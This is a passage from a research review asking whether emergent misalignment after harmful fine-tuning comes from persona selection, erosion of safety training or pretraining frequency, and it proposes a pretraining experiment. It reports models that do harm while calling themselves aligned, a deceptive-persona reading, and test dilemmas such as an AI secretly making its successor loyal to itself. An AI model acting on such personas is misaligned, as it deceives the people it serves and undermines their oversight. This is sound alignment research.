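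Collapse and selection can happen together, because a model could adopt a darker Assistant persona while representing all its characters less distinctly. One result counts against selection alone. The original models scored lower on caring and fairness when they played toxic characters, but most of the models trained on insecure code still scored high on both when they answered without a role. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a malicious character could lie on a questionnaire.

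Collapse doesn't involve a choice between characters, so the more common one has no advantage. Frequency might still affect which characters survive the damage, if models represent common ones more robustly. Nobody has compared common and rare characters in this way.

### Misaligned models that describe themselves as aligned

If fine-tuning selects a coherent persona, the model's description of itself should match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. They also took the most harmful of each model's ten answers to each of 350 questions.

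| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The same difference appeared when the models had to pick their own answer from a pair. The financial model picked its most harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time, but it picked its harmless answers 97% of the time.

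In a preliminary analysis of the activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular. Fine-tuning can apparently change one without the other, which suggests that the last three models did not adopt a whole character. However, they may have adopted a deceptive character, which would do harm and deny it. An assistant that hides vulnerabilities in a user's program fits that description. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide some support for this reading in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. After they trained GPT-4o on insecure code, deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, more than any other kind of misalignment they measured. But this explanation was devised after the results were known, and it does not explain why training on bad medical advice, which also misleads the user, produces a model that calls itself misaligned.

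Other measurements confirm that there is no single misaligned persona. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. In pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the usual eight questions, the behaviour that differed most did so by a median of 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible increase. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.07.

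The internal representations differ as well. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Olmo on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice produced similar directions associated with misalignment (cosine similarity of 0.77), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Vetter and colleagues amplified single features in Gemma 2 and found that the same prompt produced different kinds of misalignment, including megalomania and rigid rules about gender, depending on the feature.

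This variety is consistent with persona selection, since each dataset may fit a different kind of bad character. But none of these studies counted how often such characters appear in pretraining text.

### What the model represents as true

The best evidence for a coherent change comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who compared emergent misalignment with role-play. They trained a truth probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, and measured how far fine-tuning moved the scores of false statements towards 1.

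When Llama 3.3 70B was trained to play historical figures, false statements that the figure would have believed moved by only 0.05. For Darwin, one such statement was that an invisible ether carries light waves. When the same model was trained on bad medical advice, statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators moved by 0.28. In Qwen 3 8B, the corresponding shifts were 0.04 and 0.15.

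The models' behaviour differed in the same direction. The researchers inserted a false claim into a conversation as the model's own statement and then challenged the claim. The misaligned Llama model defended such claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-playing models. It also reasoned consistently from them 82% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the role-players. The gap remained when the researchers trained character models with the same recipe and number of examples, so longer training does not explain it.

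These results are hard to explain if fine-tuning merely blurs characters or teaches surface patterns, because neither should lead a model to defend a false claim and draw conclusions from it. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning selects an existing persona. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a persona, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. If selecting a familiar character leaves the representation of truth nearly unchanged, a much larger shift suggests that fine-tuning has done more than select a character.

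The comparison has limits. The researchers tested the role-playing models with a system prompt that named the character, which may have helped the model keep the character's beliefs separate from its usual ones. A more intensive form of character training gave a shift of 0.12 and a defence rate of 62%, so the depth of training may explain part of the contrast. The probe may also track how plausible a statement is in context. Finally, the 0.28 figure comes from the two kinds of statement that moved most, while neutral statements hardly moved.

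### The wearing off of safety training

According to the erosion account, harmful fine-tuning wears away the effects of safety training rather than selecting a persona. A pretrained model can already produce harmful text, and safety training suppresses it until further fine-tuning weakens that suppression. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the safety-trained model, and the safety-trained model after fine-tuning on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code models gave similar probabilities to an answer about wishing to kill dangerous people, while the safety-trained model gave it a much lower probability.

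The paper also defines an alignment direction as the average difference in activations between the first two versions. Along this direction, the insecure-code model stayed close to the safety-trained model in the early layers, then drifted towards the pretrained one in the deeper layers. But measuring a single direction cannot show whether the model's activations also changed in other directions. A malicious persona that weakened the same safety features would produce the same drift.

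Schreiber and Goldstein found evidence both for and against the view that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (r = −0.60), as the erosion view predicts, although the researchers caution that these models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. However, two pretrained models with no safety training also became misaligned in one run each.

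Broad misalignment also appeared late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which they showed no significant misalignment. Persona selection can partly explain this, because a persona's odds can grow steadily for a long time before its probability becomes noticeable. If the odds of a malicious persona start at one to a million and grow tenfold every five steps, its probability is about 1% after 20 steps, 50% after 30 and 99% after 40. But a model that learns to write insecure code before the malicious persona becomes dominant must have used some narrower solution in the meantime, which the selection of a single persona does not explain.

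Like the secure-code control, newer controls are evidence against simple erosion of safety training. When Vetter and colleagues trained four models on sound medical, legal and security answers, at most 0.42% of later answers were misaligned, compared with 17 to 35% after training on harmful answers in the same fields. Domingues and colleagues also found almost no shift after training on sound answers. Supporters of erosion could reply that harmful examples wear safety training away faster because they work directly against it. It is also hard to explain by erosion why a model did not become misaligned when Nadaf removed a pre-existing persona subspace during training, although that model did not learn the harmful task either.

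A comparison question by question provides a more precise test. If erosion simply mixed the pretrained model's behaviour back in, a question's score after fine-tuning would be roughly

score = (1 − w) × safety-trained score + w × pretrained score

where w is the share of safety training that has worn off. The safety-trained model scores well on nearly every question, so most of the variation between questions should come from the pretrained model, and the two sets of scores should correlate strongly.

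In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question from pretrained and misaligned Qwen models. Average harmlessness scores correlated at about 0.3 between the two kinds of model, which accounts for only 9% of the variance, and the variability of the scores correlated at about 0.2. On a set of 320 questions about harmful subjects, all seven misaligned models' scores differed significantly from the pretrained model's.

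This rules out a simple return to the pretrained model, but the correlation only roughly measures how much of that model's behaviour came back. The pretrained model had not learned to follow instructions and received the questions in a different format, which probably lowered the correlation. The comparison also did not include a pretrained model from another family, so some of the correlation may exist only because certain questions tend to produce harmful answers from any model.

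Activations from before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in scores, more than the pretrained model's answers did. To make these predictions, Zhang and colleagues projected each question's activations onto 150 random directions and used the squared lengths of the projections. They note that the starting model cannot fully explain the scores, because different datasets produce different patterns of scores across questions. This is consistent with all the accounts, since each gives some role to both the starting model and the training data.

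The effect of fine-tuning on harmless material is less clear than the controls suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Fine-tuning on harmful examples may therefore weaken safety training somewhat, in addition to any other effects it has.

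Erosion matters for the frequency view because it also predicts a return to common pretraining behaviour. A fine-tuned model that starts to write like a typical internet user may have selected a common persona or lost the training that suppressed one. The two explanations differ on which frequencies matter. If a developer adds text by many boastful writers to the pretraining corpus and later fine-tunes the model on insecure code, erosion predicts more boasting, even though the code contains none. Selection predicts more boasting only if the boastful writers fit the insecure code at least as well as the model's other characters.

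## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Experiments that change the pretraining data can test something that studies of finished models cannot: whether changing only how often something appears in pretraining changes which solution fine-tuning adopts. For example, a developer could add text by boastful writers to a corpus, pretrain a model on it, and then fine-tune that model on insecure code. Few researchers have run such experiments, because every change to the corpus requires pretraining another model.

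It is also hard to change frequency alone. The *Echo Chamber* mixtures, for example, varied how many worked problems used each format, but the formats also differed in accuracy. Chance is another difficulty. Yang and Park's 278 models generalised very differently even though they were pretrained on the same corpus, and most researchers can afford to train only one large model per corpus.

### Good and bad AIs in the training text

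In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AIs makes a model behave badly when it acts as an AI assistant. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each costing about $35,000 to train from start to finish. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining added 50 billion more.

One model received the ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed the documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI (9.3% of the pretraining text) and replaced them with repeats of other documents. Two more models received the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

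The main test has 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

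Before post-training, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 45% of the matched questions. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and the documents about good AIs reduced it to 9%, while those about bad AIs raised it to 51%. None of the documents about good AIs matched the textbook questions, but they still reduced the rate there from 40% to 6%. Filtering reduced it to 22%, and the documents about bad AIs left it at 40%.

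### Timing and post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million sample conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training afterward. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the matched questions when the prompt identified it as an AI.

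| Training text | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Filtered | None | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Good AIs throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good AIs in midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good AIs after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad AIs throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
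| Bad AIs in midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad AIs after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% |

The number of synthetic tokens is a poor predictor of their effect. Before post-training, documents added at the very end of training changed behaviour more than did eleven times as many documents spread over the whole of training. After post-training, the good documents worked best when they were present throughout.

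The effect of the good documents lasted through post-training, but it was smaller than Bayes' rule would suggest. Before post-training, the odds of a misaligned choice were about 0.81 to 1 for the model trained on ordinary text and 0.10 to 1 for the model that saw documents about good AIs throughout pretraining, a ratio of about eight. Under Bayes' rule, identical post-training should multiply both models' odds by the same factor and so preserve the ratio, but it fell to about five. The comparison is rough because each figure averages over thousands of questions.

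The model with bad AIs throughout does not fit the account. It started six percentage points worse than the ordinary model and finished 14 points better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. They have no clear explanation for why the model's misalignment had already fallen sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the share of bad documents was the same as before. Each corpus had only one run, so chance could account for part of the result.

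### What changed besides frequency

Besides making good or bad AIs more common in the pretraining data, the synthetic documents give the model worked answers to many of the dilemmas it will face in the test. They were written to match the test questions, and they explain why the AI chose one action over the other.

This closeness to the test seems to matter a lot. In another comparison, Tice and colleagues added 881 million tokens of fiction with likeable AI characters to midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* that gives the hero a steadfast AI companion. The fiction improved test scores far less than the documents about high-stakes dilemmas did. Good AIs were common in both, but only the dilemma documents showed them in the kind of situation the test describes. Factual recall similarly depends on the subject and the answer being mentioned together.

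The keyword list used to filter the corpus removed technical articles on machine learning along with stories about killer robots, and the repeated documents replaced them. The filtered model may have chosen fewer misaligned actions partly because it had learned so little about the arguments for them.

Post-training included about 150,000 safety examples that favour a well-behaved assistant, which is clear evidence for one persona. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining text can still affect behaviour after such evidence, but not which persona a model adopts when its post-training data is consistent with more than one.

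Earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning a post-trained model on harmless material makes it drift back towards its pretraining behaviour. Tice and colleagues found no such drift when they continued training on 1.86 million conversations made up of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models generally stayed at the level they had reached at the end of post-training. On the Bayesian account, harmless exercises should not change the odds of a misaligned persona, because they give no evidence for or against it.

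In the other test, the researchers fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned in every case, and no pretraining corpus consistently gave better protection than the others.

The odds formula partly predicts this result. The good documents had cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about five, and a single example that is ten times as probable under a harmful persona would more than offset that. But harmful advice fits both a model that is harmful everywhere and one that is harmful on only one subject, and a corpus full of trustworthy AIs should have made the model less likely to adopt the broad solution. The absence of a consistent difference is therefore evidence against the frequency view, though only modest evidence, because the documents were about deception and power-seeking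 rather than careless advice.

### An artificial world with two answers

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing frequency alone in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a study of what makes misalignment spread. For one experiment, they invented a language so that they could control everything in the pretraining data.

The language has 64 basic units, called steps. Each step has its own small grammar, which can express it as several strings of tokens. A domain is a set of 16 steps with rules about which can follow which. To make a prompt, the researchers took a random walk of three to six steps through a domain and put a label for one of twelve tasks in front of it.

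The task determines which steps belong in the answer, and every task has two variants. In the easiest task, the answer is the last step of the walk in variant 1 and the first step in variant 2. In the hardest, all 64 steps fall into two groups, and the answer lists the walk's steps from one group in variant 1 and from the other in variant 2. Neither variant is better, and variant 2 counts as misaligned only because the next stage of training favours variant 1.

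Askin and colleagues pretrained four small models on data that differed only in the share of examples with variant 2 (32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100%). They then fine-tuned every model on variant 1 across all twelve tasks and eight domains, as a stand-in for safety training. Finally, they fine-tuned each model for eight steps on variant 2 for one task in one domain, and measured how often variant 2 appeared in the other 95 combinations of task and domain.

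When this last fine-tuning stage used the easiest task, variant 2 appeared in 15 to 18% of answers outside the combination used for training, regardless of its share of the pretraining data. With the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7% in the model with the smallest share to about 15% in the model with the largest. More effective fine-tuning does not fully explain this rise, because the rate also grew from about 20% to 37% of the rate in the combination used for training.

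These effects are modest for such a large change in the data. Raising variant 2 from 32.5% to 77.5% of the examples multiplies its odds against variant 1 by about seven, and at 100% the pretraining data contains no variant 1. Over the whole range, the odds of variant 2 appearing elsewhere rose by a factor of about 2.3 for the hardest task and hardly changed for the easiest. The intervening fine-tuning on variant 1 may have removed much of the difference.

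This experiment measures the rate of variant 2, not its increase, so the models with more variant 2 in pretraining may already have been producing more of it before the last stage. The easiest task gives evidence against this explanation because it started from the same four models. A leftover preference for variant 2 should have raised the rate on both tasks, but it rose on only one. The pattern is still based on only four pretraining runs.

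### Scope and choice of persona

The experiment's signal is ambiguous about how far a behaviour extends. All the examples in the last stage use variant 2, and variant 1 predicts none of them, so variant 2 is right for that task and domain. But the examples don't determine whether to use it for other tasks and domains. In the earlier example, this is the choice between answering in French only about gardening and answering in French about everything.

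Testing how the model chooses between personas would require training examples that fit both variants equally well. For instance, the last stage could use only walks that begin and end with the same step, and the test could use walks that begin and end with different steps. The corpus also contains nothing like a persona. Each pretraining example in the mixed corpora has its own randomly chosen variant, so the model never learns about a speaker who consistently uses variant 2.

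The experiment does show that frequency can affect scope, and that the effect depends on how well the model has learned the task. In a smaller world with five domains and six tasks, Askin and colleagues found that variant 2 spread more widely to other domains when the model had learned the task well. This relationship weakened but remained after they controlled for how strongly fine-tuning had changed the training domain itself. They suggest that a well-learned task relies on one computation shared by all domains, so a change made in one domain affects the others.

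If that is right, extra pretraining on variant 2 helps a model build a general procedure for a hard task, but adds little once the model has that procedure. The curves for factual knowledge similarly flatten once a fact is well learned. This favours the view that frequency matters by making a solution easy to represent. If the preference followed the counts directly, it should have appeared for the easy task too.

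The effect extended to domains that were absent from every stage of training. In a separate run with equal shares of the two variants, fine-tuning on the easiest task raised the rate of variant 2 by 21 to 37 percentage points in two such domains, comparable to the rise in familiar domains.

The task also mattered more than the domain. Askin and colleagues confirmed this in ordinary language by training three chat models on harmful advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries about medicine, finance or sport. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring was generally more likely to be harmful when tutoring on finance than when summarising a medical text. Counting how often a subject appears in the corpus would therefore miss much of what determines where harmful behaviour spreads.

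### From persona features back to web pages

Vetter and colleagues started from 23 internal features that make a model misaligned when strengthened, and searched for the kind of text that activates them. They searched one million web documents from an open corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics, because the developers of the four models they studied have not published the pretraining data.

Many of the top documents described villains, manipulation or coercive control, and many came from blogs and from fan pages about fictional characters. Features related to sarcasm were active on mocking text about many subjects. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the search had found relevant material.

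How often a feature was active in the corpus had almost no correlation with how much misalignment it caused when strengthened (r = 0.17, p = 0.43). This is the study's closest measure of frequency, and it doesn't support the frequency view. But 23 features are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and strengthening a feature directly is different from fine-tuning.

The human-written documents caused much less misalignment than the synthetic questions and answers based on them. For three features, Vetter and colleagues converted documents into questions and answers while preserving the human-written content. Training on these produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini used the same documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers, the misalignment rate in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4%, with just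 under 10% of answers incoherent. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning had produced misalignment rates of up to 35% in that model.

A control used questions and answers inspired by random web pages to separate the effect of the content from that of the format. It gave 4.0% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 under the same settings, so the content about villains and manipulators accounted for some of the misalignment. Across models and settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the selected documents as with the random ones.

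One interpretation in the paper is that fine-tuning connects the Assistant to a persona that formed in pretraining. Stories about villains would then have little effect on the Assistant until something makes that connection. The synthetic documents in the AI experiment make it directly, because they describe what AIs do and the test prompt identifies the model as an AI. This may explain why plain documents changed behaviour in that experiment but not in this one, although the quantities also differ greatly, with 1,000 documents in one and at least half a billion tokens in the other.

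The search by Vetter and colleagues shows which text activates the features. Because they did not add or remove any of these documents in pretraining, it does not show whether that text created the features or whether more of it would make the personas easier to adopt.

### The order of exposure

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of changing the order of training examples while keeping their number the same. It uses small transformers that learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Each prompt contained four solved examples followed by a new string, and the model had to infer from the examples which rule applied.

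One set of 100 models received equal numbers of both kinds of problem throughout. For the other 100, 90% of problems at first used the last symbol, and that share gradually fell to 50%. All 100 models with the uneven start learned both rules well enough to solve new problems, compared with 22 of the 100 with the even mixture.

The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one kind of problem and continue solving the other. Models that started with an uneven mixture mostly refused only the problems they should. Those with an even mixture also refused many problems they should have solved, especially early in fine-tuning, although a tenth of the fine-tuning examples showed the correct behaviour.

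Fine-tuning apparently could not change one rule without disturbing the other because an even mixture had produced one shared mechanism for both. Disabling the second attention layer in a model trained on an even mixture reduced its accuracy to 52% on first-symbol problems and 43% on last-symbol ones. In a model with an uneven start, accuracy fell to 2% on first-symbol problems but stayed at 99% on last-symbol ones.

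The two rules were not equally frequent in this experiment, because the uneven start gave the last-symbol rule about 70% of the examples overall. Starting with the first-symbol rule instead gave equivalent results, so the advantage did not depend on which rule was more common. A second experiment used short artificial biographies governed by rules such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". Sentences that broke the rules made up 40% of the text throughout pretraining for some models and rose from 5% to 80% for others, which kept the totals about the same. Both groups were then fine-tuned on sentences that followed the rules.

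When the models wrote freely after fine-tuning, both groups almost always followed the rules. On prompts that directly triggered a rule, however, the models trained on rule-following text early gave less probability to forbidden answers. If recent text had the most influence, these models should have done worse, because most sentences in the text they were trained on just before fine-tuning broke the rules. Tice and colleagues found instead that bad documents confined to the end of training left the finished model worse than bad documents throughout, so no general rule about timing fits both results.

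Overall frequency therefore cannot fully predict what fine-tuning does. In these small models, order seems to matter because it affects whether two behaviours share a mechanism, which fits the ease view better than the frequency view. The fine-tuning data left no ambiguity about which behaviour to keep, so Bruijns and colleagues tested how precisely fine-tuning can change a model rather than how it resolves ambiguity.

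### Rules that a common default displaces

A study of pretraining gives the frequency view stronger support. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) followed a model with 11.5 million parameters as it learned to use "she" after a girl's name. After 925 training steps, the model preferred "she" for 94% of prompts like "Sue cried because". By step 3,500, its accuracy was near zero, although the training text had not changed. The model now preferred "he", the more common pronoun in the corpus.

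The rule survived in all nine runs on a collection of simple children's stories, where names like Sue are often followed by "she", but in no run on web text, where that pattern is rare. The two collections differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited the stories, replacing "she" with "he" after girls' names. The rule was lost in all three runs when they replaced every case, but in none when they replaced 44% of them, which left about equal evidence for each pronoun.

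Li and Sreedhar's clearest result concerns the use of "an" before a vowel. They changed "an" to "a" in varying fractions of these cases and left the rest of the text unchanged.

| Share of cases with "an" | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 96% | 96% |
| 48% | 67% |
| 32% | 49% |
| 24% | 29% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 0% | 0% |

Accuracy, which here means preferring "an" to "a", declined gradually. If a model had learned the overall share perfectly and applied it to every word, it would always have preferred the more common form, and accuracy would have dropped from 100% to 0% as the share passed one half. The gradual decline suggests that the balance differed from word to word or that each model had learned the rule for only some words. The result still shows that the relative frequency of two competing forms can determine which one a model prefers when everything else is held constant.

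Li and Sreedhar added examples of "she" after girls' names to the web text, at up to three times their density in the children's stories, but no run both recovered the rule and passed the experiment's controls. A high count of such examples is therefore not enough on its own to recover the rule.

This effect may matter less for current systems because they are larger. Small public models in the Pythia family lost the pronoun rule in the same way, with the largest losses in the smallest models, but the collapse had disappeared by 410 million parameters. Larger models can apparently keep a rare rule alongside a common default. None of the models were fine-tuned, so the study shows how frequency can create or remove a candidate solution, but not how a model chooses between two it has kept.

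### Equal counts of different sentences

A sentence's structure also affects what a learner infers from it. English speakers accept both "the water boiled" and "Dad boiled the water", but they accept only "the baby laughed", not "Mom laughed the baby". Linguists have proposed two explanations for how children learn to avoid this error when adults rarely correct it. One is entrenchment, in which every ordinary use of "laugh" is evidence against the use children never hear. The other is preemption, in which sentences such as "Mom made the baby laugh" are especially strong evidence because they express what the wrong sentence would have meant.

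Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, separated the two by training models with 115 million parameters on 26 million words of conversation between children and their carers. For each of six verbs, they removed either all sentences like "made the baby laugh" or an equal number of other sentences with the same verb, so the verb was equally frequent in both corpora and only the kind of sentence differed. They repeated each training run five times.

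Preemption predicts that errors such as "Mom laughed the baby" become more probable when sentences such as "Mom made the baby laugh" are removed from the pretraining data. When Wang and colleagues removed the "made" sentences for individual verbs, the errors became less probable. They think the model treats the two constructions as related, because verbs like "boil" appear in both, so training on one makes the other more probable. The probabilities of the two constructions also rose and fell together during training. When the "made" sentences were removed for all verbs at once, the errors became more probable, as preemption predicts, but the effect was weak.

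The counts were small. "Laugh" appeared in the "made" construction 99 times out of 1,781, and "smile" 15 times out of 724. Even so, the result suggests that text about one persona may not always count against another persona that would act differently in the same situation. If the two are similar enough, more text about one might make both easier to adopt.

### Size, conditions and direction

Changing the pretraining data can have large effects. Documents about good AIs made up only 1% of the text but reduced misaligned choices by almost 29 percentage points after extensive post-training. However, these documents closely matched the test. In Askin and colleagues' more controlled experiment, tripling the frequency changed the outcome by at most eight points.

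Fine-tuning data can outweigh effects of this size, as earlier research on image classifiers suggested. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), Wang and Russakovsky found that classifiers could inherit biases from a pretrained model, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning set corrected them, often with little loss of performance. Any influence of frequency should therefore be easiest to see when the fine-tuning data are almost evenly balanced between the two solutions.

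The effect of frequency also seems to depend on how well the model has learned a behaviour. Frequency mattered for Askin and colleagues' hardest task but not for the easiest, and it affected whether a rule survived in small models but apparently not in somewhat larger ones. Two familiar personas in a large model are more like the easy task, so if frequency works only by helping a model learn, making one persona ten times as common may change very little.

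More text about a behaviour usually made it more likely, but there were exceptions. The model trained throughout on text about bad AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary model, and the models trained on most of their rule-breaking sentences late followed the rules better after fine-tuning. In both cases, later training discouraged the unwanted behaviour, and exposure may have given the model a distinct representation of it that this training could suppress. Ambiguous fine-tuning data discourage neither solution, so this mechanism should not apply. For two matched personas, the best guess is that frequency has at most a small effect, in favour of the more common one.

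## How the question could be tested

To test this directly, researchers could make one of two otherwise equal characters more common in pretraining, fine-tune the model on behaviour the two share, and see which one it then resembles. No study found so far has done this. Askin and colleagues varied the frequency of two answer variants, but no speaker in their corpus consistently used either variant. The commenter's proposal about two assistants who like the beach has the right outline but lacks controls. Researchers have already developed most of these controls for other purposes, and the following proposal combines them.

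### Two advisers with one habit in common

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) requires a persona to have consistent values across documents, so each invented character needs many documents that show the same habits. Suppose two characters, Hobson and Pratt, both give practical advice and end it with a proverb about the weather, but differ in a dozen other habits. For example, Hobson tells people to start with the hardest part of a job and to travel by train, while Pratt tells them to start with the easiest part and to take the bus.

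The fine-tuning set would contain 300 ordinary questions with sound answers that end in a weather proverb and show none of the other habits. The test questions would ask about planning a job or a journey. A model could also learn to add proverbs but otherwise remain the ordinary Assistant, so researchers should compare how often Hobson's and Pratt's habits appear among the answers that show either, and report separately how many show neither. If the model has adopted Hobson, his habits should appear together in the same conversations. If they appear independently, the model has learned separate habits that occurred near weather proverbs.

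The documents about the two men should differ only in their names and habits. Leaving the names and habits blank until the text is finished, as in the university stories of *Story Imprinting*, stops the writing model from adding other details that go with them. Researchers could then check the match as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) did. It matched 7,814 pairs of documents from the same kind of source by length and by how well the model could predict them beforehand, then randomly chose which document in each pair to insert.

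Fine-tuning can also change answers for reasons unrelated to either character. In *Story Imprinting*, GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused charity in 16.3% of questions before training and in 69.2% after training on stories that assigned the two moral positions to elite and non-elite characters at random. The test therefore needs a control model, fine-tuned on the same questions with the proverbs removed. If that model also recommends starting with the hardest part, the advice did not come from the shared habit.

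### Ratios and absolute numbers

A ratio of 10 to 1 could mean ten documents against one or a million against 100,000, and the views disagree about whether the difference matters. The design should therefore vary the ratio and the rarer character's count separately:

| Ratio | Documents about each, rarer character at 1,000 | Documents about each, rarer character at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 10,000 and 10,000 |
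| 10:1 | 10,000 and 1,000 | 100,000 and 10,000 |
| 100:1 | 100,000 and 1,000 | 1,000,000 and 10,000 |

Merullo and colleagues found that linear representations of facts formed reliably after about 1,000 to 4,000 joint mentions. If personas behave similarly, the rarer character would be near that threshold in the middle column and above it in the last one. A frequency effect that appears only in the middle column would suggest that the model had not learned the rarer character properly.

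The amounts of text are manageable. At 700 tokens per document, the 10:1 condition with 110,000 documents needs 77 million tokens. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted 79.9 million tokens into a corpus of 100 billion and found no loss of general ability. They randomly assigned passages to appear between 0 and 256 times, and removed 7,540 existing documents that matched the inserted ones. They also found that a text's share of the corpus affects memorisation, since models remember a password better when it appears once in a small corpus than once in a large one. Every run should therefore use a corpus of the same size, with the new documents replacing ordinary ones.

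The rarer character may still be too rare to learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found a sharp threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. Above 30%, accuracy rose steadily. Two men with a dozen habits each take far less capacity to store than the 320,000 people in those biographies, but the result is still a good reason to keep the characters simple and to treat the 100:1 condition with caution in small models.

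The model will probably learn something about each adviser from documents about the other. Banaei and colleagues found that papers they had never inserted became more probable after training on other papers from the same source. Their log-likelihood rose by 0.042 per token, whereas inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their held-out partners. If each document taught the model a tenth as much about the other adviser as about its own subject, a ratio of 10 Hobson documents to 1 Pratt document would act like (10 + 0.1) ÷ (1 + 1), or about 5 to 1. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of frequency.

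Hobson should be the common character in half the runs and Pratt in the other half. Suppose the model favours Hobson's habits by 3 to 1 for reasons unrelated to frequency, and a tenfold difference in frequency multiplies the odds by 3.2. The odds in favour of the common character are then about 9.5 to 1 when it is Hobson and about 1.05 to 1 when it is Pratt. Averaging the logarithms of these odds gives 3.2 to 1, the effect of frequency alone. Averaging the percentages (90% and 51%) would give 71% instead of the correct 76%. Mukherjee and colleagues also found straight-line relationships between persona rates only after a probit transformation, which stretches the ends of the percentage scale much as log odds do.

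### Checks before fine-tuning

Each pretrained model must be able to play both men. Warstadt and colleagues ran a similar check by fine-tuning on unambiguous data for each rule separately, and they excluded results for any rule on which the model's control score was below 0.7. Excluding runs is riskier in this experiment because models will fail more often at playing the rarer character, so the remaining runs may be unrepresentative. It would be better to report the failures alongside the main result.

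Both characters must also fit the fine-tuning answers equally well. Researchers could measure this by putting a passage about Hobson in the prompt, adding up the log probabilities the model assigns to the 300 answers, and repeating with Pratt. The match must be close, because an average difference of 0.77% in probability per answer compounds to 10 to 1 over the whole set, as large as the frequency gap under study. Swapping the characters' roles doesn't solve the problem, because the model may predict answers more accurately for whichever character is common. Frequency would then act through the evidence as well as through the prior, as it does with famous historical figures. The analysis should include any remaining difference in fit as a separate term.

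Researchers could measure extractability with the description-length method that Lovering and colleagues applied to competing features. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found this method more stable than ordinary probing. They would train a classifier to distinguish each man's advice, with names removed, from that of an ordinary adviser. The training samples for the two men would need to be the same size, or the measurement would partly reflect the number of training examples.

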